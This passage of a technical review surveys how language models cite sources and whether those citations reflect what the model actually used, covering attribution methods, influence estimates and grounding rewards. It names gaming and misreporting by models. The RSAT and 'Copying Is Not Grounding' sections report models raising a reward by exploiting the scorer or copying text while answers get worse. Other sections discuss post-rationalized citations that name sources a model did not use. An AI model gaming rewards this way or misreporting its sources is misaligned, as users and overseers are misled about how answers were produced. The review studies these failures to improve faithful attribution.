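Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are search agents, models that learn to issue searches, read the results and answer. Their developers trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and a program rewards the good ones. The reward depended mainly on how well the final answer matched a reference answer. Khan and Bhuyan asked whether this training also improves citations, since a model that learns to find answers in documents might also learn to track where it found them.

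They found no sign of it. Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from the base model by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points, and every 95% interval included zero. R-Search had a higher rate than the base model on all four datasets, but only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when a citation anywhere in the answer counted. The null result probably arose because these rewards don't check citations, so an agent that gives the right answer with the wrong marker gets full credit.

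According to Khan and Bhuyan, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven points. A fall that large would halve the rate on Natural Questions and HAGRID, so training could have removed a third of these errors there without the study detecting it. The measurements are more precise on RAGTruth, where the base rate is only 2.9%. The intervals for Search-R1 and ReSearch there exclude a fall of more than 0.7 points, or about a quarter of the base rate.

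The agents had also learned to search over several turns, but Khan and Bhuyan gave them five fixed passages and one chance to answer, so that every model had the same evidence. The study therefore can't show how the agents cite when they choose their own searches. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the agents' rates cover somewhat different questions from the base model's. The study also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of further training on search data, because it didn't include a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning.

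### What a moved citation shows

In the Heath Ledger case, a few words changed the citation without adding any evidence, which shows that the model's choice of marker is sensitive to wording. Khan and Bhuyan go further and conclude that the citation was never evidence of where the answer came from.

The planting test does not show that the original citation was wrong. The model may have read the actor's name in passage 1, then chosen which passage to cite by looking for similar words. In that case the original citation named the passage the answer came from, although the method of choosing it was unreliable. To find out whether passage 1 mattered, one would have to delete it, which the planting test does not do, and see whether the answer changes. Even then, the result would be hard to interpret if the model had also memorized the name in training.

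A moved citation may sometimes be reasonable, because the prompt told the model to answer using only the passages, and the altered passage does contain some of the answer's words. The planted words "Heath Ledger plays the" leave out the role, so they cannot support the sentence. But four words from a shorter sentence might state the whole fact, and citing them would be correct. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but have not checked by hand how often it occurs. They also always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a tendency to cite whatever comes last would raise the rate.

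The test can also miss post-rationalization. A model could answer from its weights, then compare the meaning of each passage with its answer and correctly cite the article about Ledger. Planted fragments would not change its citation, but the citation would still be unfaithful. The true share of unfaithful citations could therefore be higher or lower than 14%.

Evidence from inside a model suggests that answering and citing are partly separate. *How Do LLMs Cite?* examines how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides whether to add a citation. Its main experiment gives the model one document. For example, the document says that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the user asks for Uganda's capital. The researchers ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other, a technique called activation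 patching, and measured

score = (D_patched − D_irrelevant) / (D_relevant − D_irrelevant)

where D is the logit for opening a citation bracket minus the logit for ending the sentence. A score of 0 means that the copied part had no effect on the choice to cite, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the citation.

The internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question had a strong effect, even though the question was the same in both runs. That state apparently records whether the same name appeared in the document. The state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most important influences. When the researchers made the components involved in citing 20% stronger, the model produced more than 90% of the missing citations, and its answers hardly changed.

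This fits the idea that a model can choose a marker by matching names. But the model may also find the answer in the document by matching names, so name matching does not show that the document went unused. The patching experiment also covers only the choice between citing one document and citing none, while the planting test involves a choice among five. Strengthening the same components on HotpotQA, where the model has to cite exactly the documents that the answer requires, raised the share of fully correct citations only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

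### Rewarding citations that affect the answer

Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to training, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the planted words. This would probably make citations less sensitive to stray wording, but a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore fragments at the end of a passage, without learning which passage it had used.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward a more direct sign of use. Let r be a statement in the answer, C the full context and E the sentences that the model cites for r. A citation is necessary if removing E makes r less likely, and sufficient if E alone keeps r likely:

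necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

When these are added, the full-context terms cancel, which leaves

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Of the five passages returned for the question about the Moon's diameter, only passage 1 gives the correct figure. Suppose the model writes "3,475 kilometres" with probability 0.8 when it is given all five passages, 0.9 when it is given only passage 1, and 0.1 when it is given only the other four.

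| Citation | Probability with only the cited text | Probability without the cited text | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.20 |
| All five passages | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.08 |
| Passage 4, on tides | 0.1 | 0.8 | −2.08 |

The reward clearly separates the right passage from the wrong one, but citing everything earns almost as much as citing passage 1 alone. Chuang and colleagues therefore exclude most citations longer than 384 tokens. Duplicate passages are also a problem because citing only one earns nothing, as with leave-one-out scores, while citing both earns the full reward.

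Chuang and colleagues first use the reward in best-of-N sampling, where the model proposes ten lists of citations for each statement and a program keeps the list with the highest reward. They then train the model to prefer these improved citations to its original ones, so that it no longer needs to generate ten lists.

The experiments started from LongCite-8B, a model that other researchers had already trained to cite sentences in long documents. Its citation score averaged 73.8 on five sets of tasks. Best-of-N sampling raised the score to 77.5, training raised it to 77.9, and the two together raised it to 79.1. GPT-4o computed these scores by judging whether the cited sentences support each statement and whether each citation is relevant. This differs from the reward, which measures whether the model used the cited sentences.

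ContextCite, which also estimates use by deleting text, scored 68.9 on the same tasks with 256 ablations per answer. Chuang and colleagues attribute their higher score to choosing among citations the model has already proposed, which is easier than scoring every sentence from scratch. The metric may also explain part of the difference. If the model bases a statement on a sentence it misread, a faithful attribution cites that sentence, but GPT-4o marks the citation as wrong.

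Training on this reward can make a model cite too much, as the example suggests. The improved citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals, and when a model was trained on them directly, its average citation across the five sets of tasks grew from 84 to 153 tokens. Its score on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues corrected this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the rejected answers, so that length no longer distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones. With this change, the HotpotQA score rose to 71.5.

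Best-of-N sampling picks citations by their measured effect on the statement, so those citations have a causal basis. For the trained model, the published results don't show how often deleting a cited sentence changes what the model writes. In both cases, the model writes the statement before its citation. SelfCite improves the report of what the statement depended on, but doesn't make the statement depend more on the context. Training barely changed the accuracy of the model's answers, from 69.6 to 69.8.

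### Reading citations from logits

*Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (Albarede, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) presents LoDIT, a method that derives citations from the model's logits instead of having the model write them. A program labels each document in the context with an unusual token, such as "AA" or "BB", and reads the logits of these labels as the model generates each token. The program cites document AA for a sentence if the logit of "AA" is above 3 for more than 75% of the sentence's tokens.

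An ordinary model's logits for such labels depend heavily on how common the labels are in its training data and where the documents appear in the prompt. Albarede and colleagues therefore train the model on about 20,000 answers with known citations, both to predict the next word of the answer and to bring the label logits close to fixed targets. The target is 4 for a document that the reference answer cites, 2 for one in the context but not cited, and −2 for one not in the context.

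Albarede and colleagues' training method does not ensure that the resulting scores capture an explicit causal influence of each document on the answer, although they describe the scores that way. When the model writes the word "rib", the logits for "rib" and "AA" come from the same hidden state, so "AA" may score high even if document AA did not cause the model to choose "rib". The training targets come from reference citations, so the model learns to predict good citations. For a given document, every word of a sentence has the same target, even words such as "the", so the scores can't be expected to show which words depended on that document.

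The paper defines a faithful citation as one whose document both supports the statement and was a cause of it, but states that its citation metric checks only whether the document is in the context and supports the statement. The table uses this metric to compare LoDIT with MIRAGE, which measures how documents change the output, and with the same Llama model trained in the usual way to write citations.

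| Dataset | MIRAGE | Trained to write citations | LoDIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous questions) | 52.9 | 84.5 | 82.7 |
| QAMPARI | 23.7 | 51.1 | 41.9 |
| ELI5 (requests for explanations) | 39.5 | 39.9 | 53.3 |

LoDIT beat ordinary citation training on citation quality only on ELI5, but it did better on all three datasets on an overall score that also covers correct answers and justified refusals. LoDIT's citation scores affect whether an answer is shown, because the program replaces the answer with a refusal if no document scores high enough. This does not show that the document shaped the answer's content.

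LoDIT's main advantage is speed. It took about 0.4 seconds per question on ASQA, while a version that ran the model with and without the context took about 0.8 seconds and had a lower overall score. The slower version measured changes in the label scores, not in the probability of the answer, so this comparison also doesn't test whether the model used the sources it cited.

### Choosing the evidence first

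If a model picks its evidence before it writes, it can't attach a convenient passage afterwards. This is the idea behind Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, who split the work into three steps:

1. Select short spans of text that are relevant to the question.
2. Arrange the spans into groups, one for each sentence of the answer.
3. Write each sentence from its group of spans and the sentences already written.

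The spans in each group then become the citation for that sentence. If the model received only those spans and the earlier sentences when writing, it could not take a fact directly from the rest of the documents. This guarantee would be stronger than SelfCite's or LoDIT's because it would hold for every answer, regardless of what the model had learned about citing.

The actual system is less strict, because in the writing step the model sees the documents with the chosen spans highlighted and can also read the text around them. Human judges assessed a version that combines planning and writing in one step, which further weakens the separation between sentences. They found 109 sentences that the cited spans did not fully support. About 42% of these were partly supported, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the highlighted span or in the next one.

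Slobodkin and colleagues asked people whether the cited text supported each sentence. They compared their method, which cites short spans, with a standard prompt that asks the model to cite whole documents as it writes. In question answering, 94.4% of sentences were supported with their method and 87.6% with the standard prompt. In summaries of several documents, their method scored lower, at 79.9% compared with 89.3%. Support is harder to achieve with short spans than with whole documents. In the question-answering task, each sentence's citations averaged 48 tokens with their method and 2,153 with the standard prompt, and people could check the shorter citations faster.

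Even a strict version would not prove that the spans caused the content. A model that already holds an answer in its weights could select spans that match it, even if it would have written the same answer without them. Rerunning the writing step with a span removed or altered would test this, and would be easy because the system already keeps a separate list of spans for each sentence.

### Citing the cells of a table

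Tables allow more precise citations than prose because each fact has its own cell. *RSAT* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) trains models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions about tables in short reasoning steps. After each step, the model gives the row and column numbers of the cells that support it. A step might state that a team had 15 wins and cite the cell that contains 15.

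Training has two stages. The model first imitates 1,000 examples written by Claude Opus 4.5, which teach it the format. It then learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = R_answer + 0.3 R_valid + 0.5 R_faith + 0.2 R_brief + R_format

The terms reward answering correctly, citing cells that exist, citing cells that support the reasoning step, and citing no more than about three cells per step. The last term penalizes output in the wrong format. To compute R_faith, a separate language model estimates the probability that the contents of the cited cells imply the reasoning step.

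The paper's "faithfulness" score measures how well the cells support the step. It depends only on the text of both, so it would be the same if the model had ignored the table and guessed correctly. Imitation alone gave Qwen 7B a score of 0.234, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.977. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy removed R_faith from the reward, the score fell from 0.977 to 0.117 for Qwen 7B and from 0.972 to 0.031 for Llama 8B.

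These drops show that the other rewards alone don't produce supported citations. With Qwen 7B, the model trained without R_faith still cited real cells and slightly improved its answers, from 0.619 to 0.635 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. This agrees with Khan and Bhuyan's finding that rewarding correct answers does little to improve citations, although the two studies measured different properties.

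The same scoring model was used for both training and evaluation, so part of the gain may come from the system learning to write steps that this model scores highly, for instance by copying the cells. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge the problem and call for human evaluation. They argue that a system merely exploiting the scorer would not depend so heavily on R_faith. But a system can't learn to exploit a scorer without receiving its scores, so we would expect the drop without R_faith whether or not the system was exploiting the scorer. They also point out that answers improved during reinforcement learning, but the experiment without R_faith suggests that most of that improvement came from the other rewards.

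Their comparison with post-hoc attribution is also weaker than it looks. They asked the same small models to answer first and list the relevant cells in a second step, and only 12.7% of the outputs had the required format. Most of the failures were empty or unstructured replies, so the result shows that small models have trouble producing this format. It provides little evidence about methods such as ContextCite, which don't need the model to write a list.

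Tables would make it simple to test whether a model used the sources it cited. If a step cites a cell containing 15 wins, a researcher could change the cell to 12 and run the model again. If the citation is faithful, the step should change to 12, and any answer calculated from it should change too. Changing a cell that the model did not cite should leave both as they were.

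## What happens when the model already knows the answer?

In the earlier example of two passages that both gave the Moon's diameter, the model answered "3,475 kilometres" with probability 0.95 with either passage in its context and 0.10 with neither. Suppose the model has since learned the diameter in training and now gives the same answer with probability 0.95 even without the passages. Most attribution methods compare the answer's probability across contexts. That probability is now the same in every context, so every difference is zero.

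| Score of each passage | 0.10 with neither | 0.60 with neither | 0.95 with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each passage alone | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Shapley value or Integrated Gradients | 0.425 | 0.175 | 0 |
| ContextCite weight, in log-odds | 2.57 | 1.27 | 0 |

An irrelevant passage about tides also scores zero, so a program that discards low-scoring passages might throw away the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

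The zero scores depend on the model answering from its own knowledge when the passages are missing, which real models do unreliably. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) used questions that a 7-billion-parameter model had answered correctly without any documents. Adding search results lowered its accuracy by 51.2 percentage points, or by 41.6 points when the results were certain to include the right passage. Scoring required an exact match with the reference answer, so some answers counted as wrong may only have been worded differently. But if irrelevant text distracts a model this much, deleting the one useful passage from a crowded context can worsen its answer to a question it could answer without documents, which would give that passage a positive score.

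A score of zero from a deletion method predicts only the effect of deleting the passage, and editing the passage can still change the answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed the context over their own knowledge 94–99% of the time, even for facts they were most certain of. If an operator changes the diameter in a zero-scoring passage to 3,600 kilometres, the answer may well change to 3,600.

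### Scoring the same passages before and after training

Trinh and colleagues tested how attribution scores change when a model learns what its context says. They fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity texts and scored the same contexts before and after. When the models answered without context, LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6% and Qwen 3 8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%, so training had taught them much of what the questions required.

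The WMDP-Cyber++ dataset has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. The context for each question contains six segments, three from texts used for fine-tuning and three from texts that were not. GPT-4o picked the most relevant segments and joined them into one readable document, keeping track of where each came from.

To compare the two rankings of the segments, Trinh and colleagues used rank-biased overlap:

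consistency = (1 − ρ) × Σ_d ρ^(d−1) × A_d

A_d is the share of segments that the two top-d lists have in common. With ρ = 0.5, half the weight goes to whether both rankings put the same segment first. Identical rankings score 1, and two random orders of six segments score about 0.31 to 0.33 on average.

| Method | LLaMA 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
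| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Several of these figures are barely better than random. The scores of ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also shrank after fine-tuning, as the Moon example predicts. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, because it compares internal states rather than measuring the answer's probability. Trinh and colleagues report no control in which they scored an unchanged model twice, so some of the inconsistency may come from the methods' own randomness or from other effects of fine-tuning.

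They also tested how useful the rankings were before fine-tuning, by measuring how much of the full context's benefit to the model's accuracy remained with only the top segments and how much was lost without them. TracLLM did best in seven of nine comparisons. On Qwen 3 8B, keeping only its top two segments preserved 79% of the benefit, and removing them eliminated 63%. A method can therefore find useful segments for one version of a model and rank them very differently for the next.

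Finally, Trinh and colleagues tested whether the scores show which segments the model had learned in training. They used only questions that the fine-tuned model, but not the original, answered correctly without context. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they labelled a segment "in-context" if it received at least an equal share of the positive credit, and "in-weight" otherwise. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they also considered how well the model could produce the response without context. Guessing would label 50% of segments correctly, and the best result was 52%, from TokenShapley on LLaMA.

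Even a method that perfectly predicted the effects of deletions would probably fail this test. The fine-tuned model can answer these questions without any of the six segments, so deleting one should make little difference, whichever collection it came from. The result still shows that nobody should use these scores to work out what a model learned in training.

### Is a zero score a mistake?

Trinh and colleagues distinguish the effect of a segment's text from the role of the knowledge in it. They want any segment that helps support a correct answer to score high, even if the model's weights hold the same knowledge. By that standard, a score of zero is unfaithful for a passage that states the right diameter.

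But zero is the right score for predicting what would change this output, because deleting the passage would change nothing. Rankings should also shift after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the effects of deletion. When all six effects shrink towards zero, small accidental differences decide their order. The results therefore show that deletion scores are poor evidence of whether a passage supports the answer, but not that they are poor predictions of what deleting it would do.

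A correct zero doesn't show that the model ignored the passage. The model may have copied the figure from the passage even though it could have recalled it without the passage. Deleting the passage can't distinguish a copied answer from one that came entirely from the weights.

Two further checks remove some of the ambiguity. A program can test whether the passage supports the answer, which distinguishes a passage stating a fact the model already knew from an irrelevant one. It can then run the model with no documents. If the answer's probability falls, another passage probably contained the same fact. If it stays at 0.95, the model can produce the answer from its weights alone.

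The ambiguity matters more when developers use deletion scores as a reward in training. SelfCite's reward, which Trinh and colleagues mention, compares a statement's probability when the model is given only the cited text with its probability when that text is removed. If the model can state a diameter without the passage, the probability is 0.95 in both cases, and the reward for citing the correct passage is log 0.95 − log 0.95 = 0. The reward for citing the passage on tides is also 0, so small random differences may decide which citation training reinforces.

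SelfCite still improved citations overall, so enough statements must have given a useful signal. Developers could strengthen that signal by skipping statements that are already likely without the documents, or by adding a separate reward for citing text that supports the statement.

### Did the answer come from the context or the weights?

Other methods are meant to trace the knowledge in the weights to its sources in the training data. Of these, only influence estimates are meant to predict what would happen if a source were removed from training.

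| Method | What it identifies | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier of internal states | context or weights | the model's state resembles its state in earlier examples of that kind |
| Source-aware training | a training document | the model has learned to associate the document's name with such statements |
| Text search, or Steerling's retrieval | a training document | the document resembles the output |
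| Influence estimate | a training document | training without the document would probably have changed the output |

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell whether an answer came from the context or the weights. They created examples in which only one source was available:

1. Choose a name in a Wikipedia passage and test in three ways whether the model can produce it without the passage.
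2. If the model succeeds at least once, remove every mention of the name from the passage, so that the model has to recall it.
3. If the model always fails, leave the name in the passage, so that the model has to read it there.
4. Add an unfinished sentence that calls for the name, and record the model's internal state as it completes the sentence.

The main classifier takes a weighted average of the hidden states h_ℓ from all the model's layers and computes

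P(weights) = σ(w · Σ_ℓ α_ℓ h_ℓ + b)

where σ converts any number to a probability, and training sets the layer weights α_ℓ, the list w and the constant b. On new examples from three models, it scored 0.91 to 0.96 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the internal states contain information that the wording does not.

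But the classifier may have learned to detect whether the answer was in the prompt instead of which source the model used, because the answer was in the prompt in every "context" example and in none of the "weights" examples. To check this, Brink and colleagues placed the answer to a known question inside an unrelated paragraph. The main classifier's score fell to 0.724, and that of a more complex version fell to 0.541, close to guessing. The main classifier therefore depends partly, but not entirely, on whether the answer appears in the prompt.

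When both the passage and the weights could supply the answer, the classifier labeled the source "context" 87.1% of the time. Brink and colleagues conclude that models prefer the context. A deletion test would score many of the same passages near zero, and both results could be right, since a model can read a fact that it could also have recalled. However, the experiment has no independent record of which source the model used, and the researchers did not intervene to find out, for example by blocking the model's access to the passage partway through its computation.

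Prompts that contradict what the model learned in training provide better evidence, because the answer then shows whether it came from the prompt or from training. On these prompts, the classifier scored 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for an earlier classifier trained on such conflicts.

The classifier may still help an operator decide which answers to check. When the passage was irrelevant but the classifier labeled the answer "context", the risk of a wrong answer was up to about 70% higher. When the model needed the passage but the classifier labeled the answer "weights", the risk was about 30% higher. The labels don't identify which passage or training document was responsible for an answer.

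### Teaching a model to name its training documents

Source-aware training puts a label for each document into the training text so that the model can later cite the document from memory. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tested this on a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each document a label. After training the model on all of them, they trained it to answer questions with citations for half of the documents and tested it on the other half.

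When the model answered correctly, its first choice of identifier was right 47.3% of the time. This required placing the identifier after every sentence, which made the training text about 80% longer. Placing it only at the end of the document worked poorly, probably because the model learned to produce the identifier after a whole document rather than after a single fact. This placement worked better when the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier.

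The method did not transfer easily to real documents. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly invented documents, using titles as labels. On questions about scientific papers, 2.4% of the model's citations were correct when titles appeared at the end of each chunk of text, and 2.5% when titles appeared after every fact.

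Huang and colleagues then generated two kinds of practice questions. Some gave the model a title and asked for facts from that document, and others asked for an answer with the titles of its sources. Training on these questions raised the share of correct citations to 32.6% for scientific papers, and from 2.4% to 24.4% for invented documents. The questions added 2.75 billion tokens to an original collection of 390 million.

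The model did more than guess titles that sounded right. In a separate test on invented documents, 55.9% of citations were correct when the right title closely matched the statement, and 40.0% were correct even when, on average, hundreds of other titles matched it better.

Khalifa and colleagues want models to cite the documents their knowledge came from. In their experiment, a correct citation identifies a document the model learned the fact from, because each fact appeared in only one document and its shuffled copies, but most facts in real training data have many sources. Huang and colleagues count a citation as correct if it matches a reference document or, for longer answers, if the document supports the statement. The model may still have learned the fact elsewhere, as with Steerling's retrieval. Neither team retrained a model without the cited documents to see whether its answers changed.

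### Estimating the influence of training documents

Retraining a large model without each document in turn is impractical, so researchers estimate the effect with an influence function:

influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L(z) is the model's loss on training document z, and L(q) is its loss on the answer. The gradients ∇L show how each loss changes as the weights change, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. The score is high if learning from z makes the answer more likely. The formula assumes training ended at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models.

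Text search takes much less compute than an influence function but finds mostly different documents. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) used both word matching and an influence function to rank 100,000 training documents for each of 100 prompts. For the model OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents on average. That is far more than the 0.1% expected by chance, but too little for one list to replace the other. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods and also found low agreement between those based on gradients, those based on internal states and those based on wording.

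Retraining can test whether influence functions find the right documents. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia, then trained another without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and without many of those that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts with enough coverage in Wikipedia fell by only 3.2 points, from 20.5%.

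The net change was small because the second model's gains partly offset its losses. Of the roughly 660 facts the first model knew, the second failed to learn 261, but it learned about 160 that the first did not know. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, with the text in a different order, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Even so, the second model learned about 60% of the facts the first knew, without the sentences the first had most likely learned them from.

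For each of the 261 lost facts, Sindlinger and colleagues examined the ten sentences with the highest influence scores. Only 19% of these sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, while 66% mentioned one. A sentence that mentions only Paris may still have made "Paris" a more likely answer, so its high score is not necessarily wrong, but a reader can't use it as a source for the fact.

Repetition makes sources harder to trace in the training data, as it does in the context. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts and varied how many documents stated each one. As the number rose from 1 to 50, the share of those documents found by two influence methods fell, from about 90% to below 10% for TRAK and from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC.

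Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to how the methods calculate gradients. The usual gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. For a token the model predicts with probability 0.99, this factor is 0.01, so the tokens the model has learned best contribute almost nothing. The methods then average over the whole document, which weakens the signal further. When Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

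They also tested the correction on a separate set of facts by retraining. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered the model's factual accuracy by 8% with the original scores and by 40% with the corrected gradients. With both changes, the drop for EK-FAC grew from 30% to 46%. These results are causal evidence about the effect of removing many documents together, but they don't show the effect of removing any single document.

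## Does attribution make answers better grounded?

Attribution computed after a model has finished its answer does not change that answer. *MegaMem* (2026) presents a retrieval system for very long contexts. After the model has answered, a separate program picks out the retrieved documents that support the answer. When the developers removed this program, answer quality stayed the same, but the average number of documents reported as sources rose from 2.31 to 5.00, which gave readers more to check.

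Attribution can affect grounding if a program uses it to check each statement against the sources that caused it, or to have the model answer again from those sources alone. Developers can also reward a model during training for statements that its sources support. All three approaches have produced gains, but these are evidence for causal attribution only if a simpler way of choosing sources, such as searching for similar text, would not have produced them too.

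### Checking a statement against its sources

Cohen-Wang and colleagues reasoned that a statement is more likely to be wrong if the sentences that caused it don't support it. They tested this on answers that Llama-3-8B gave to 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions:

1. Use ContextCite, with 256 runs of the model, to find the k sentences that most influenced the answer.
2. Have the model combine the question and its answer into one statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris".
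3. Give the same model only the selected sentences and ask whether it can conclude that the statement is correct. For HotpotQA, give it the whole of each short document that contains a selected sentence.
4. Use the probability of "yes" as a verification score.

The AUC measures how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. Asking the same question with only the top sources, instead of the entire context, improved the AUC by up to 5.0% on HotpotQA and 4.8% on Natural Questions. It still stayed below about 0.66 on HotpotQA and 0.74 on Natural Questions, so the check would miss many errors.

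The improvement may have come just from shortening the context, which averaged 42 sentences on HotpotQA and 103 on Natural Questions. The experiment did not test an equally short selection made another way. In the Antarctic example, ContextCite finds the McMurdo sentence that the model misread, but a search for "McMurdo" and "January" would find it too. Causal scores have a clear advantage over such a search only when the misread sentence does not resemble the statement.

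They can also cause false alarms. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the model's previous sentence, so ContextCite may credit no source for it, even though the context supports it. The same can happen when the model learned the answer in training. In both cases, a search for supporting text could still find the right passage.

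*PAVE* (2026) presents a newer form of this check, which compares a draft answer with evidence extracted from the documents retrieved for the question. The comparison tests whether the documents support the answer, but it doesn't measure which of them caused it.

### Answering again from fewer sources

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also had Llama-3-8B answer each question twice, first from the full context and then from only the k sentences that ContextCite ranked as most important to the first answer. The table shows the change in F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, from the first answer to the second. Each dataset again had 1,000 questions.

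| Sentences selected | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3% | not tested |
| 2 | +2.7% | not tested |
| 4 | +3.1% | −0.4% |
| 8 | +1.3% | +0.6% |
| 16 | 0.0% | +1.2% |
| 32 | not tested | +1.3% |
| 64 | not tested | +0.6% |
| 128 | not tested | −0.1% |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that pruning the context to the sources behind a wrong answer could correct some errors. If the model used the right source but other text distracted it, a shorter context may help it read the source correctly. If it used the wrong source, they expect pruning not to help. For example, if a model gave the Moon's diameter as "384,400 kilometres", which is its distance from Earth, pruning would keep the passage on distance and might remove the one that gives the diameter.

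The accuracy gains are small, and the experiment did not measure whether the context supported more of the answers. As with verification, the only comparison was with the full context, so ranking sentences by relevance to the question might have done as well.

Later work on pruning does not settle this. *Shapley Context Pruning* ranks sentences by Shapley values, but those values come from a separate network with about 3 million parameters. That network was trained to score sentences higher if people had marked them as supporting evidence, so its scores don't measure what the answering model used. BM25, a standard keyword search, did better at finding a single fact hidden in a long text.

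The best evidence that causes matter comes from *Learning What Matters* (Allchin, 2026), which compares two ways of training the same kind of selector, a program that chooses which blocks of a long context to keep. One version learned from a larger model's attention weights, and the other from the blocks whose removal changed the answer. On a task that required several facts, the attention-trained selector scored between 36% and 98% across training runs, while the other scored at least 99% in every run. One reason was that the larger model attended to outdated facts that its answer did not use.

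Because only the training labels differed, the result shows that measured causes predict what a model needs better than attention does. It doesn't show that they are better than a search for supporting text, because Allchin chose tasks in which the evidence was known exactly, and the blocks that supported the answer were largely the ones that caused it. On questions about ordinary text, a different compression method, KVzip, did better in its original form.

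### Rewarding supported sentences

Training could have a larger effect because it changes what the model writes. A common reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support, as judged by a second model called a checker. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) found that models can raise this reward by copying.

They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes eight answers, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. They also tried two common defences, a penalty for drifting away from the original model (a KL penalty) and a penalty for copying. Another method, DPO, uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the better-supported one. The table shows results on ASQA, as percentages except for the number of words.

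| Measure | No training | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO with copy penalty | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 87.1 | 98.9 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 94.6 |
| Copied words | 38.8 | 72.8 | 39.2 | 11.8 | 53.4 |
| Words per answer | 73.5 | 13.7 | 60.0 | 36.9 | 55.7 |
| Empty sentences | 21.5 | 18.1 | 28.5 | 67.4 | 16.9 |
| Refusals | 6.1 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 64.5 | 1.7 |
| Exact match | 45.5 | 27.6 | 41.8 | 20.2 | 41.8 |

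A word counts as copied if it belongs to a run of at least five words that also appears in the passages. A sentence counts as empty if the checker accepts it given only the question, as with "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match is the share of correct short answers that appear in the model's answer.

With plain GRPO, the reward almost reached its maximum while the answers became much less useful. To explain this, Pham and colleagues divide an answer's sentences into copied ones, in which at least half the words are copied, and authored ones, which the model wrote itself. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and authored sentences that the checker accepts, then

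R = s_a + ρ (s_c − s_a)

Before training, the checker accepted 95.8% of Qwen3.5-9B's copied sentences on ASQA and 84.7% of those it wrote itself. An answer with 30% copied sentences would have an expected reward of 0.847 + 0.3 × 0.111 = 0.880. Raising the copied share to 90% would increase this to 0.947, even though the model's own sentences would be no more reliable.

At these acceptance rates, copying everything would give a reward of 0.958, so copying alone does not account for the 98.9% that training reached. Leaving out risky sentences probably explains much of the rest. After training, 81% of the answers contained no authored sentence.

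Two other checkers also favored copied text in almost every case. People who labeled 131,087 sentences from another dataset found errors in 12.2% of the authored sentences and 1.9% of the copied ones.

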